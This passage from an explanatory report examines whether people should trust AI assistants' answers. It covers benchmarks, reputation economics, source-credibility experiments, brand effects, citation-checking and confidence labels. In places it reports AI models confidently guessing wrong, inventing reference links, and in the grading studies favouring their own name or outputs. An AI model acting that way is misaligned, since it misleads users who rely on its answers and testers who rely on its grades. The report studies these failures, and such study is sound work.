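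The test seems sound within its limits. A provider could in principle train a model on the published questions, but across 86 models the scores on public and private questions were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.991. Artificial Analysis works with the companies it rates, and in November 2026 it launched a different test in partnership with Google DeepMind, so it is less independent than a tester without such ties. The larger limitation for the tenant is that the models had no access to the web. An assistant that finds the right GOV.UK page has much less need to guess, and the test doesn't measure how often an assistant finds the page or how faithfully it rewords it.

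### The same question on different days

The same product can give different answers to the same question, because the model selects its words partly by chance and a search may find different pages each time. Few people have measured this variation for the questions the public asks. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact complained that no independent public-interest body systematically evaluated chatbots, and said it was developing its own test.

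For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from that project, staff at the charity Full Fact asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They marked by hand the responses to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. They judged the responses on factual accuracy, openness about sources and doubts, up-to-date information, consistency, and balance on questions that matter to democracy.

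The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. But some presented old rules or figures as current, and several gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom where England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules. Both faults could mislead the tenant, because the relevant law changed in May and applies only in England. Clear failures of consistency were rarer, and Full Fact found only a handful, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

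Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate any product's accuracy rate, and the charity chose them partly because they were awkward. But they do show that a correct answer on Monday doesn't guarantee one on Sunday. A user who checked the assistant's answer about notice last month and found it right has good evidence for that answer, but weaker evidence for whatever the assistant says today.

Easy questions produce the same effect on a larger scale. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts came in families of four closely related versions. The five best models got between 96% and 98% of prompts right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across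 repeated attempts and related versions. Nearly three-quarters of the remaining wrong answers came from misreading images, so the result has less bearing on legal questions. But it shows that a model's score on single attempts can be well above the share of tasks it reliably gets right.

### When a good name keeps a seller careful

Another reason to trust a provider on a single claim might be that it has a lot to lose. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler analyze this incentive in "The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance" (1981). They consider a seller who could secretly supply a cheaper version of a product at full price. Buyers can't see the difference beforehand, but they discover it afterwards and never return. The seller will supply the good version as long as the future profit from those buyers is worth more than the money it would save by cheating them once.

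The price must stay above cost, because a seller who makes no profit on repeat customers loses nothing when they leave. Klein and Leffler use the same reasoning to explain costly logos and advertising. A firm can recover that spending only by continuing to trade under its name, so it forfeits the money if customers discover it has cheated them.

Carl Shapiro's "Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations" (1983) works out how large the profit margin has to be. If the good version costs *c*, the worst version costs *c*₀, and *r* is the interest rate over the time that buyers take to discover the quality, the price must be at least

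*c* + *r*(*c* − *c*₀).

Suppose a careful assistant costs its provider £15 a month for each subscriber and a careless one costs £5. If subscribers notice the difference within a month, and interest is 1% a month, a price of £15.10 a month is enough to keep the provider careful. If they take two years to notice, interest over that period is about 27% and the price has to be £17.70, while if they never notice, no price is high enough.

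Buyers can't judge some features of a product even after normal use. Michael Darby and Edi Karni called these credence qualities in "Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud" (1973). Their example is the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, so she never learns whether she needed the operation, and her satisfaction is weak evidence of the surgeon's honesty.

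Users notice the errors in some AI answers but not in others. A provider whose assistant writes bad code will soon lose programmers, but claim 4 is closer to the appendix example, because the tenant may never learn that it was wrong. No provider is cheating her on purpose, but the theory also covers how much a company spends on searching more pages or testing a model before release. This spending attracts fewer customers when it prevents errors that nobody would have noticed.

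By the same reasoning, customers may push providers away from restraint. A user sees immediately when an assistant says it doesn't know, and may switch to one that always has an answer. She usually doesn't see that a confident guess was wrong. This is an inference from the theory, and nobody has shown that it explains the high hallucination rates of some popular models. Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests award points, and Artificial Analysis (2025) made the same complaint when it launched AA-Omniscience. The two explanations are compatible, since a provider that wants customers also wants high test scores.

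Outside testing can correct part of the problem by revealing errors that people would never have caught. Artificial Analysis attributed Argon's high place on its index in September partly to fewer hallucinations, so Google got public credit for a quality its users could hardly have observed themselves. Published tests do this only for the kinds of questions they include.

Reputation is also a weaker guide when the product is often replaced. Shapiro's buyers judge what a seller will deliver next by what it delivered last, which works if the product stays much the same. If a provider releases a new model every few weeks, most of what users have learned is about models it has already replaced. The provider still has a motive to protect its name, because its next model will carry the same name. But its reputation is evidence about the company's habits, such as how thoroughly it tests a release,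 and only indirectly about the model that wrote claim 4.

### What reputation can justify

Relying on a provider's reputation takes the user almost no effort, and a reputation can draw on far more experience than one person will ever have. Someone who checks twenty answers and finds no errors has learned less than she might think, because a system that is right only 90% of the time would pass that test 12% of the time. A test with 3,000 questions measures a model's score to within about two percentage points, and millions of users will run into rare failures that no individual would meet.

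A provider's reputation is a useful guide only if it reflects what people have found out about the provider, and popularity often doesn't. In an older test by the consumer organisation Which?, Perplexity scored highest and ChatGPT second-lowest, though almost half of the AI users in the Which? survey used ChatGPT. Many of them presumably chose it because they had heard of it first.

The advice charity choosing an assistant for its staff has much more to gain from a good record. Suppose it expects 10,000 conversations a year, with five claims in each. An assistant that is right on 95% of claims will make about 2,500 false ones, and one that is right on 90% will make about 5,000. Choosing the better assistant halves the errors, even if the charity doesn't know where they will occur. It should still run a trial on its own housing questions before signing a contract, because the published average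 may come from a very different mix of questions.

The record provides a starting estimate for a single claim. Using the invented figures for common and obscure questions, the tenant should start at 95% if she knows nothing about how hard her question is, and move towards 68% once she learns that the rule is new and has exceptions. How low her estimate must fall before it is worth checking the GOV.UK page depends on how serious a mistake would be, and she could lose her home.

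## Does the developer's name change how far people believe an answer?

All users see a provider's name, but few have seen its track record. Since the 1930s, psychologists have studied how the name on a text affects how much readers agree with it. Research on AI is newer, and much more of it compares AI with people than one company's AI with another's.

### The same article under different names

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave history students at Yale a booklet of four articles on disputed subjects. Each article ended with the name of its supposed author or publication. For the same text, some students saw a name that most of the class trusted and others saw one that most of the class distrusted. The students had rated the names five days earlier, in what they thought was a national opinion survey. About 94% called the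 physicist Robert Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with about 1% for the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

The table gives the net change of opinion, which is the share of cases in which a student moved towards the article's conclusion minus the share in which a student moved away from it.

| Subject | Trusted name | Net change | Distrusted name | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling antihistamines without a prescription | *New England Journal of Biology and Medicine* | 22.6% | A mass-circulation picture magazine | 13.3% |
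| Whether atomic submarines were feasible | Robert Oppenheimer | 36.0% | *Pravda* | 0.0% |
| Blame for the steel shortage | *Bulletin of National Resources Planning Board* | 22.9% | A right-wing newspaper columnist | −3.8% |
| The future of cinemas | *Fortune* | 12.9% | A film-gossip columnist | 16.7% |
| All four | | 23.0% | | 6.6% |

The names also changed how students judged the reasoning. Among students who already agreed with an article, 72% thought the facts justified its conclusion when it had a trusted name, and 51% when it had a distrusted one. Among students who didn't already agree, the figures were 50% and 37%. But the name made no difference to what students learned. They answered 84% of factual questions correctly after reading an article with a trusted name and 82% after one with a distrusted name.

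The main analysis covers only 61 students because few came to all three sessions. This makes the results for individual topics uncertain, and the gossip columnist's lead over *Fortune* amounts to about one student. The overall pattern is better supported. In 2004, Chanthika Pornpitakpan reviewed five decades of such research and concluded that credible sources generally persuade people more.

When Hovland and Weiss questioned the students again four weeks later, the gap had closed. Net change had fallen from 23.0% to 12.3% for trusted names and risen from 6.6% to 14.0% for distrusted ones. Psychologists call this delayed rise the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss thought that students had absorbed the content equally well under either kind of name but had been reluctant to accept it from a distrusted one, and that this reluctance faded as the content came to mind without the name. Other researchers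 have found the effect hard to reproduce. If it does occur with AI, a tenant who dismissed claim 4 because it came from a chatbot might recall the 12-month rule a month later as something she had read somewhere.

### When people go by the name

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, from 1986, describes when a source's name matters. People who are willing and able to think about a message take the central route and weigh its arguments. People without the interest, time or knowledge take the peripheral route and go by cues such as the speaker's expertise. In a 1981 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and a colleague, students considered a proposal for a compulsory exam before graduation. Those who thought the exam might begin the next year responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who thought it was ten years away responded mainly to who had proposed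 it.

The tenant has a strong motive to think carefully, since her home is at stake. But claim 4 comes with no argument to weigh, and she knows little about the law. Unless she opens the link, the assistant's name is one of the few things she can judge the claim by.

A name also tells the reader whether the source is a person or a machine. The media researcher S. Shyam Sundar uses the term "machine heuristic" for the rule of thumb that machines are objective because they follow fixed procedures and have no feelings or interests. If people rely on this rule, they should find the same text more credible when they think a machine produced it.

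### A person or a machine

Experiments on health advice mostly contradict that prediction. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which a fictional patient asked for advice from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Participants rated the credibility of the advice about diet and chest pain from 1 to 5, giving the nurse an average of 3.53, the AI nurse 3.13 and ChatGPT 3.21.

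The difference between the two AI sources was small enough to be chance, so describing the AI nurse as a medical specialist gave it no clear advantage over ChatGPT, a general chatbot. Landrum and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have benefited from its fame, or that people already assume general chatbots know about health. Not everybody preferred the human. People who were more sceptical of medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was weak (0.18).

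The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Half the participants read advice that fitted common sense, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. The other half read equally accurate but surprising advice, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because other signs made a heart attack unlikely. Ratings averaged 3.46 for the common-sense advice and 3.12 for the surprising advice, and the gap was wider for chest pain than for diet. Judging advice by common sense resembles the coherence check that Sperber and colleagues describe, and is similarly weak at catching plausible mistakes.

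The researchers excluded participants who couldn't say where the advice had come from, so the source probably has less effect in ordinary use, where people pay less attention to it.

Two experiments in Germany tested the machine heuristic more directly. In February 2024, 1,059 adults read an identically worded exchange about nanoparticles in sunscreen with either a chatbot called ChatAI or a scientist called Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt. Participants rated the scientist as more objective and more trustworthy, with trustworthiness scores of 5.64 out of 7 for the scientist and 5.11 for the chatbot. The researchers had expected people to trust the chatbot more because it would seem more objective. Participants also found the text more objective when it appeared gradually, as in a live chat, than when it appeared all at once. Chatbots usually display answers gradually, whether or not the answers are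 right.

The other German experiment, from October 2023, tested whether a warning makes people more cautious. Half of its 508 participants read that ChatAI's data sources were unknown and that the quality of its information might be poor. The warning did not significantly change how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It slightly lowered their ratings of its objectivity, but by less than the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. More than half of the participants failed a question about whether they had read such a warning, but excluding them from the analysis barely changed the results.

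People in these experiments may be trusting humans more rather than trusting machines less. Hovland and Weiss could not tell which, because every article in their experiment had a name on it. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) included comments without a label. Among the 415 participants who correctly recalled their label, trust averaged 3.69 for comments labelled as human, 2.88 for those labelled as AI and 2.71 for unlabelled ones. The difference between AI and no label was not significant, so here the human label raised trust and the AI label did not lower it.

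In an earlier experiment, reported in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) showed 606 people short reference texts laid out to look like ChatGPT, Wikipedia or plain text. Participants rated the texts as similarly credible in all three layouts. They found the half that ChatGPT had written clearer and more engaging. The subjects were uncontroversial, such as Canada and the Academy Awards, and each participant saw only one layout, so nothing prompted anyone to think about the source.

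### One company or another

Most of the evidence on rival AI brands comes from surveys. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025. On average, 29% said they trusted ChatGPT, 18% Gemini, 12% Microsoft's Copilot and 12% Meta AI. Most other brands were below 10%, mainly because few people had heard of them. Very few knew of Claude or the search assistant Perplexity.

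These gaps reflect fame at least as much as trust. In each country, between 68% and 79% of people had heard of ChatGPT, while 59% had heard of Gemini in the United States and 36% in Denmark. If we assume that roughly three-quarters of respondents across all six countries knew ChatGPT and half knew Gemini, then trust among people who knew each brand was almost level, at 39% for ChatGPT and 36% for Gemini.

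The wording of the question matters too. In the Reuters Institute's survey, the United Kingdom was the only country where trust in ChatGPT did not exceed distrust. Yet a few months later Enock and Margetts found that most British adults trusted chatbots at least somewhat on most subjects. They asked about chatbots in general, and their four-point scale, from "not at all" to "very much", had no neutral answer. Respondents trusted chatbots less than experts, online search, and friends and family on most subjects, but more than newspapers and television.

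People can also associate a brand with a country and its government. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China in early 2025, all recent users of both Chinese and foreign AI products. On five-point scales, respondents rated the Chinese assistant DeepSeek only slightly above ChatGPT for competence and reliability (3.58 against 3.50). The gap was larger for emotional trust, such as willingness to share their feelings with the assistant (3.44 against 3.18).

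DeepSeek's advantage depended on how much respondents trusted their government. Among those with little trust in government institutions, the two systems scored almost the same for competence (3.36 for DeepSeek and 3.38 for ChatGPT). Among those with a lot of trust, DeepSeek led by 3.81 to 3.62. Respondents were rating two different products, so some of the overall gap may reflect real differences in how well each works in Chinese. Those differences would not easily explain why the gap grows with trust in government.

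An experiment can rule out differences between products by using the same system under two names. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate either government surveillance or social media with a chatbot. It was introduced as DiscoveryAI, from an American company, or ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Both names referred to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued against whatever view the participant had started with.

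Before the debate, participants thought the two systems were equally capable but had less confidence in the Chinese one's good intentions and integrity. Afterwards, their opinions had moved about ten points out of 100 towards the chatbot's side, and the label had no detectable effect on the size of the shift. So a name can lower the trust people report without making them harder to persuade. However, both company names were invented, so neither had a reputation, and participants were debating opinions rather than deciding whether to accept a fact.

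Nobody seems to have published the direct test, which would put the names of real AI companies on identical answers and ask people how far they believe them. Researchers could show the tenant's five claims to different groups, labelled as coming from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or an unknown company, and ask which claims each group accepts. Because claim 4 is false, the results would also show whether a respected name increases overreliance. Without this test, it remains possible that people report quite different levels of trust in different brands but believe their answers almost equally often.

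### A rating from outside

Some proposals would have an independent body vouch for AI products, so that buyers don't have to rely on the maker's name. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), 100 German-speaking adults saw pictures of smart fridges and voice assistants from invented brands. Some pictures included a traffic-light label that supposedly rated the product against the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI. Participants trusted products with better labels more, were more willing to use them and would pay more for them. Advertising slogans had no such effect.

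The labels did not change what participants thought of the brands. This may be because people judge a product separately from its maker. A simpler explanation is that participants may not have remembered which logos had a green light, since they saw each of the 16 unfamiliar logos only once and rated them at the end.

Pfeuffer assigned the labels at random and didn't explain how products earned them, so people were responding to the label alone. An official-looking label with no real testing behind it might work just as well. Products without a label received about the same ratings as those with a yellow light, so a company that expects a red light would do better to go without a label, if it has the choice.

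### When the reader is an AI model

AI models now grade many answers that other models write, and the name attached to an answer can strongly affect its grade. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write ten short blog posts. Each model then chose the best post for each title and rated every post's quality. The posts had no label, the true author's name or a false one.

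Claude chose its own posts 47% of the time when they were unlabeled, 60% when they were labeled as its own, and 18% when they were labeled as Gemini's. Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time when they were unlabeled, 11% when they were labeled as its own, and 51% when they were labeled as Claude's. Across the experiment, false labels shifted choices by up to 50 percentage points and quality ratings by up to 12.

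These results come from 30 posts and three models, and they are a poor guide to how people behave. Models may have learned associations with company names from human writing, but a model can also favour its own name. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), a GPT model rated a GPT-powered chatbot safer than a Claude-powered one (4.61 to 4.36). After the researchers gave the model a false identity, it rated the Claude-powered one safer (4.66 to 4.50).

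The models' preferences also differ from the public's. In the experiment by Saraf and colleagues, Claude's name raised scores and Gemini's lowered them, while in the Reuters Institute's survey Gemini came second and few people had heard of Claude. *Label Over Logic?* reports that labels biased people's judgements of faulty arguments more than they biased the models'.

Biased AI judges could still mislead people indirectly. If a tester uses a model to grade answers and leaves the companies' names on them, a provider's reputation can influence the scores meant to check it independently. Saraf and colleagues recommend hiding the names, which takes almost no effort.

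### Does use lead to trust, or trust to use?

ChatGPT leads in awareness, use and trust, but its name need not be the cause. People may trust it because they use it and it has served them well. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) calls this learned trust, and distinguishes it from a person's general readiness to trust and from trust that varies with the task and its risks. In the German experiment with the warning, frequent chatbot users found ChatAI more trustworthy, and this association was much stronger than the effect of the warning. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found that university students trusted ChatGPT more if they saw it as competent, consistent, clear and easy to use. Users can judge these qualities, at least roughly, from experience.

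Trust could also lead to use, because people who already trust AI are more likely to try a chatbot and keep using it. A survey taken at one time can't show which came first. Both may also depend on how readily a person trusts in general. In the experiment by Landrum and colleagues, participants with more experience of AI rated the two AI sources higher, but they also rated the human nurse higher. Using ChatGPT doesn't show people how competent a nurse is, so at least part of the link between experience and trust probably comes from the kind of people who use AI.

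Researchers could separate these explanations by giving new users the same assistant for several months, under a famous name for half of them and an unknown name for the rest. If trust came mainly from use, it should rise in both groups and end up at about the same level. Trust learned through use draws on some evidence of accuracy, which having heard of a company doesn't provide.

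## Do people check the claims when they can?

Anyone can look up what an assistant says, whatever they think of the company behind it. Many assistants make this easier by putting links next to their claims, as the tenant's did for claims 2 and 4. Most people say they check AI answers at least sometimes. Browsing records show that people rarely open the sources an AI system cites, but some check in ways those records miss.

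### What people say they do

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) report a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Only 14 said they always verified the answers and 39 said they never did, which leaves 94.7% who verified some of the time. The researchers asked how often people took each of seven steps, including looking for more information online, reviewing the AI's sources and discussing the topic with a friend. Someone who had discussed an answer with a friend just once could therefore probably count as verifying some of the time.

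On a five-point scale, respondents' average agreement was a lukewarm 3.41 with "I often double-check AI responses for accuracy" and 3.12 with a statement that they don't fact-check unless the information seems obviously false. Yet 81% had noticed at least one false or inaccurate answer in the previous month, so most knew a check could be worthwhile.

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports quite different numbers. In its online survey of 187 chatbot users, conducted around the end of 2024 and nearly all from Germany and Switzerland, 38% said they always verified answers, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. The researchers recruited people through a university's channels and LinkedIn and asked them mostly about hallucinations, which may have encouraged them to present themselves as careful. Some respondents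 said both that they checked everything and that they relied on the chatbot's summaries without question.

The results depend a great deal on how the question is asked. Ryser and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. Both this figure and the 94.7% can be true, because the same person can check one answer and accept the next.

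The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 4% of respondents in 27 markets say they always or often click through from AI chatbots to the original news sources, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. All three figures are shares of everyone surveyed, and 91% of respondents don't use chatbots for news. Among the 9% who do, about 44% say they always or often click through (between 37% and 53%, allowing for rounding in both figures). Many more people get news from search engines and social media, so the gap doesn't show that chatbot users are less careful.

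Chatbot users may even be more suspicious when they click. They were more likely than search or social media users to say they clicked to verify the news or find out about the source, and less likely to say they wanted more detail. But these chatbot users are unusually interested in news, and the Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds best.

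### What browsing records show

For *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues at the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults throughout March 2025 instead of relying on their memory. They studied AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google puts above many search results. About 18% of searches produced an Overview, and people clicked on a source cited in it in just 1% of their visits to those pages.

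When a search showed an AI Overview, people clicked on the ordinary results below it in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no Overview. They ended their browsing session in 26% of visits, compared with 16%. These differences remained after the researchers allowed for the length and wording of the query and for each person's habits, though observational data can't show that the Overviews caused them.

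The 1% is probably a little too low. The researchers counted only the first three links in each Overview and collected the Overviews in April, when some may have cited different pages from the ones people saw in March. Some visitors may not have read the Overview. A click on an ordinary search result can also be a check, but even with those clicks included, fewer than one visit in ten led directly to a page Google had offered.

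Checking was also rare in a small experiment by Ouyang and Narechania (2026), *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*. Twelve undergraduates asked nine assistants questions such as why leaves change colour in autumn. The researchers told them to judge how accurate each answer was but did not mention references. The rates of hovering over references and clicking on them stayed below 25% on every assistant. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5.

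The same researchers had separately scored 1,517 references from these assistants, in the versions available in July 2025. On accuracy, ChatGPT's references averaged 3.25 out of 4, Claude's 3.23 and Gemini's 3.19, while those of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged 2.27. Invented or dead links got the lowest possible score. The students were still satisfied with systems whose references were poor, including Qwen. Twelve students are too few to rank the assistants by how much people check them, and all nine products have changed since. But a user who doesn't open references can't tell that one assistant's are worse than another's.

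Part of the gap between surveys and records comes from counting people in one and answers in the other. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 197 participants each asked ten questions and received answers with citations. Over the whole session, 42% of participants checked at least one citation, but they checked citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. Moving the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the web address, was enough to count as a check.

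Records of clicks on citations miss people who ignore the link and search independently. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, looking up more information online was among the most common ways to verify an answer.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded those independent searches by having participants install a browser extension that listed the pages they opened. Each of 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions. The screen already showed a chatbot's answer to each question, with working links. For every participant, three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong. A button next to each answer opened a Google search for the question, and participants could also message the chatbot or use any other website or AI tool. They earned 10p for each question they answered correctly.

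The researchers wanted questions that current chatbots get wrong. Most of the questions they first considered had become too easy, so they wrote five of the six themselves, choosing facts on which web pages seem to conflict.

| Question | Correct answer | Chatbot's wrong answer | Source of the confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which global investment firm committed a $5 billion India-focused fund in 2025? | None | BlackRock | Firms made similar investments in other years or amounts |
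| Which country has the most forest per person? | Suriname | French Guiana | French Guiana is a territory, not a country |
| When did a country first recognise internet access as a basic human right? | 2009 | 2000 | Estonia gave access a legal basis in 2000 without calling it a basic human right |
| Which non-primates first recognised themselves in a mirror? | Bottlenose dolphins | Asian elephants | A later study of elephants became more famous |
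| Which South American country is second to Brazil in plant diversity? | Colombia | Venezuela | Sources disagree about Venezuela's number of species |
| Which single man-eating animal caused the most deaths? | The Champawat tigress | The *Anopheles* mosquito | Mosquitoes spread disease but don't eat people |

Most people behaved the same way on all six questions. Eighty-two opened at least one page outside AI tools for every question, 63 never did, and 54 did so for some questions but not others. Afterwards the researchers asked everyone how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, and 115 people described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. At least 61 of those 115 had opened ordinary web pages either for every question or for none. Some may have used other AI tools selectively, but people's descriptions suggest more case-by-case judgement than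 their browsing does.

The chatbot's own links accounted for only 1% of the non-AI pages that people opened. So people who checked nearly always did so through their own searches, and counting clicks on citations would have missed almost all of that checking. The 1% figure for AI Overviews therefore doesn't measure the share of answers that people verify.

Yazan and colleagues then tested what predicted whether participants would open an ordinary page. Neither the correctness of the chatbot's answer nor the participant's familiarity with the topic made a detectable difference. People were somewhat more likely to look when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot. Those who trusted chatbots more checked less, and the coefficient for trust was more than six times the size of the one for perceived difficulty.

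The researchers call this prior trust, but they measured it after the task, by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as "AI chatbots are reliable". By then, participants who had looked things up had probably found several of the chatbot's mistakes, so checking may have lowered their trust, as well as low trust leading them to check. The consistency of each person's behaviour doesn't depend on that measurement. After accounting for differences between people, the researchers found that differences between the six questions explained none of the variation in who opened ordinary pages.

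People who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, probably in part because of how the researchers built the quiz. For each question, they used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. A quick search could therefore easily turn up a page that agreed with the chatbot, and many participants said they looked for agreement between sources. Looking for agreement should work better on everyday questions, where most pages agree and are right.

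Participants who generally consulted other AI tools scored higher. But they scored no better on questions where they consulted more tools than usual, so their higher scores may come from the kind of people they are rather than from consulting the tools. Familiarity with terms such as "hallucination" and "token" didn't predict who would check, though it did predict who found the right answer when the chatbot was wrong.

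Trusting the chatbot helped people when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Over all six questions the two effects cancelled out, because the chatbot was wrong half the time. With an assistant that gets 95% of claims right, the trusting participants would have done better on average while still accepting most of its errors.

Participants also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was friendly. Half of them saw a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, and the other half saw a neutral one. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's tone when explaining how they had decided. The effect of tone on accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

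These participants probably checked more than people do in ordinary life. The page reminded them they could search, they knew the researchers could see which pages they opened, and most people who began the survey dropped out when they learned they would have to install an extension. Even so, 28% of those who stayed opened no other page.

### Citations that people don't open

Links can also discourage people from checking an answer by making it look as though somebody has already checked it. One of eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed said of a link that "it makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

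In March 2024, Ding and colleagues measured how citations affect trust. About 300 people asked a GPT-4 chatbot whatever they liked and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with no citations, one or five. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was small enough to be chance, so having any citation seems to have mattered more than having several.

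The researchers showed some participants random citations, left over from other people's questions, instead of the real ones. They report that even random citations raised trust, but their numbers support this only weakly. In an analysis that adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, citations added 0.39 points and making them random took away 0.27, leaving a gain of 0.13. Ratings varied so much from answer to answer that a gain this size could easily be chance.

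The penalty for random citations is uncertain too. People hovered over a citation in fewer than one answer in ten, and most people who didn't hover couldn't have known that the citations were irrelevant. Answers whose random citations people checked averaged 7.55, which isn't nearly low enough to lower the whole group's average by a quarter of a point. The group that got random citations may simply have included more sceptical people.

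Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral give stronger evidence in "Human Trust in AI Search" (2025). In a randomised experiment with a sample representative of the American population, links and citations increased trust in AI search results even when those references were wrong or invented. The two experiments suggest that many readers treat a citation, like a well-known name, as a sign of quality that they don't need to examine. A tenant who judged by links alone would trust claim 4, which is false, over claim 3, which is true but has no link.

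People who checked citations gave lower trust ratings than people who didn't. Ding and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means not monitoring them, so a reader who trusts an answer doesn't inspect its sources. On this view, doubt leads people to check. Checking could also lower trust, since finding an irrelevant source is a good reason to doubt an answer. But trust in later answers didn't fall after people had checked a random citation, which is some evidence that doubt comes first. The experiment had only 193 checked answers, too few to settle the question.

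### Labels that tell people how sure to be

A system could instead tell people which answers need checking. Warren and colleagues, several of whom then worked at Meta, tested this with 5,151 American adults in June 2025. Each participant looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong in a dangerous or obvious way. The wrong plant advice was to water it every day, and the wrong drug advice gave a starting dose five times too high.

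Some screenshots had no indicator. Others showed the chatbot's confidence as high or low, in a text label, a speech bubble or a percentage (85% or 30%). The rest had icons for sources, some with a sentence about how far the sources agreed.

The indicators had small effects. Before participants learned whether the answer was right, those who saw a plain confidence label or source icons reported slightly more trust than those who saw a percentage. Answers with indicators often did no better than answers without them.

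Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 and of incorrect answers at 3.63. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, answers marked as high-confidence scored 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. The labels were uninformative, because the researchers had assigned both to right and wrong answers alike, but they changed ratings about as much as actual correctness did.

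Once the researchers told everyone whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to trust, but correctness had a very large effect. This is to be expected, since people who know whether an answer is right don't need a hint. Labels could still do harm in ordinary use, where nobody reveals the correct answer soon afterwards. Trust also fell further when a wrong answer had come with a high-confidence label, so a provider with unreliable labels may lose credibility with users who find out.

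Participants in the experiment gave their impressions of a picture. They couldn't click on a source and didn't have to act on the answer, so the results can't show whether a low-confidence label would lead people to look things up. The interviews give a reason to doubt that confidence labels would help people decide what to check. Some people took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right, and one thought that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, so she didn't need to.

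### Why people check so little

Leaving an answer unchecked can be sensible, since most questions matter little and checking takes time. Whether checking is worth the effort depends on how likely a mistake is and how serious it would be. A quarter of Ryser and colleagues' respondents said that they checked according to how serious a mistake might be, and one trusted the information completely if it was fine to be wrong but only "70-80%" if it had to be right. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 38.9% said that important or high-stakes subjects prompted them to check.

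The browsing data don't show whether people do what they describe. Chapekis and colleagues didn't separate searches about medicines from searches about films. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the stake was ten pence for every question. That was about 29 seconds of the participants' pay, so skipping a two-minute search may have been reasonable.

Checking efficiently also requires people to notice which answers are likely to be wrong, and the evidence on this is discouraging. Participants in the quiz looked up the chatbot's wrong answers no more often than its right ones. Those who judged the screenshots barely distinguished a safe drug dose from one five times higher. The sense that something sounds off, which many respondents say they rely on, is therefore a poor guide to what needs checking. People can still use their effort well by checking the claims that would do the most harm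 if false.

Some people check answers in ways that a browser extension can't record. A tenant facing eviction might ring Shelter or ask a neighbour who has been through one, and a programmer finds out whether code works by running it. Someone who closes the browser after reading an AI Overview may have already known the answer and only wanted to confirm it, or may never act on it. An unopened link is therefore much weaker evidence of overreliance than a wrong decision.

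Some people are still careless. The 12 students rarely consulted the references, even though their task was to judge accuracy. According to Ryser and colleagues, more than half of the employees in the KPMG and Melbourne survey said they had made mistakes at work because they relied on AI too much. The stakes at work are often higher than ten pence. One quiz participant reported using ChatGPT all day and so "kind of blindly" trusting it.

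If people who trust an assistant check its claims least, they also find the fewest of its errors, so their trust can persist whether or not the assistant deserves it.

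## What happened when people relied on well-regarded systems that were wrong?

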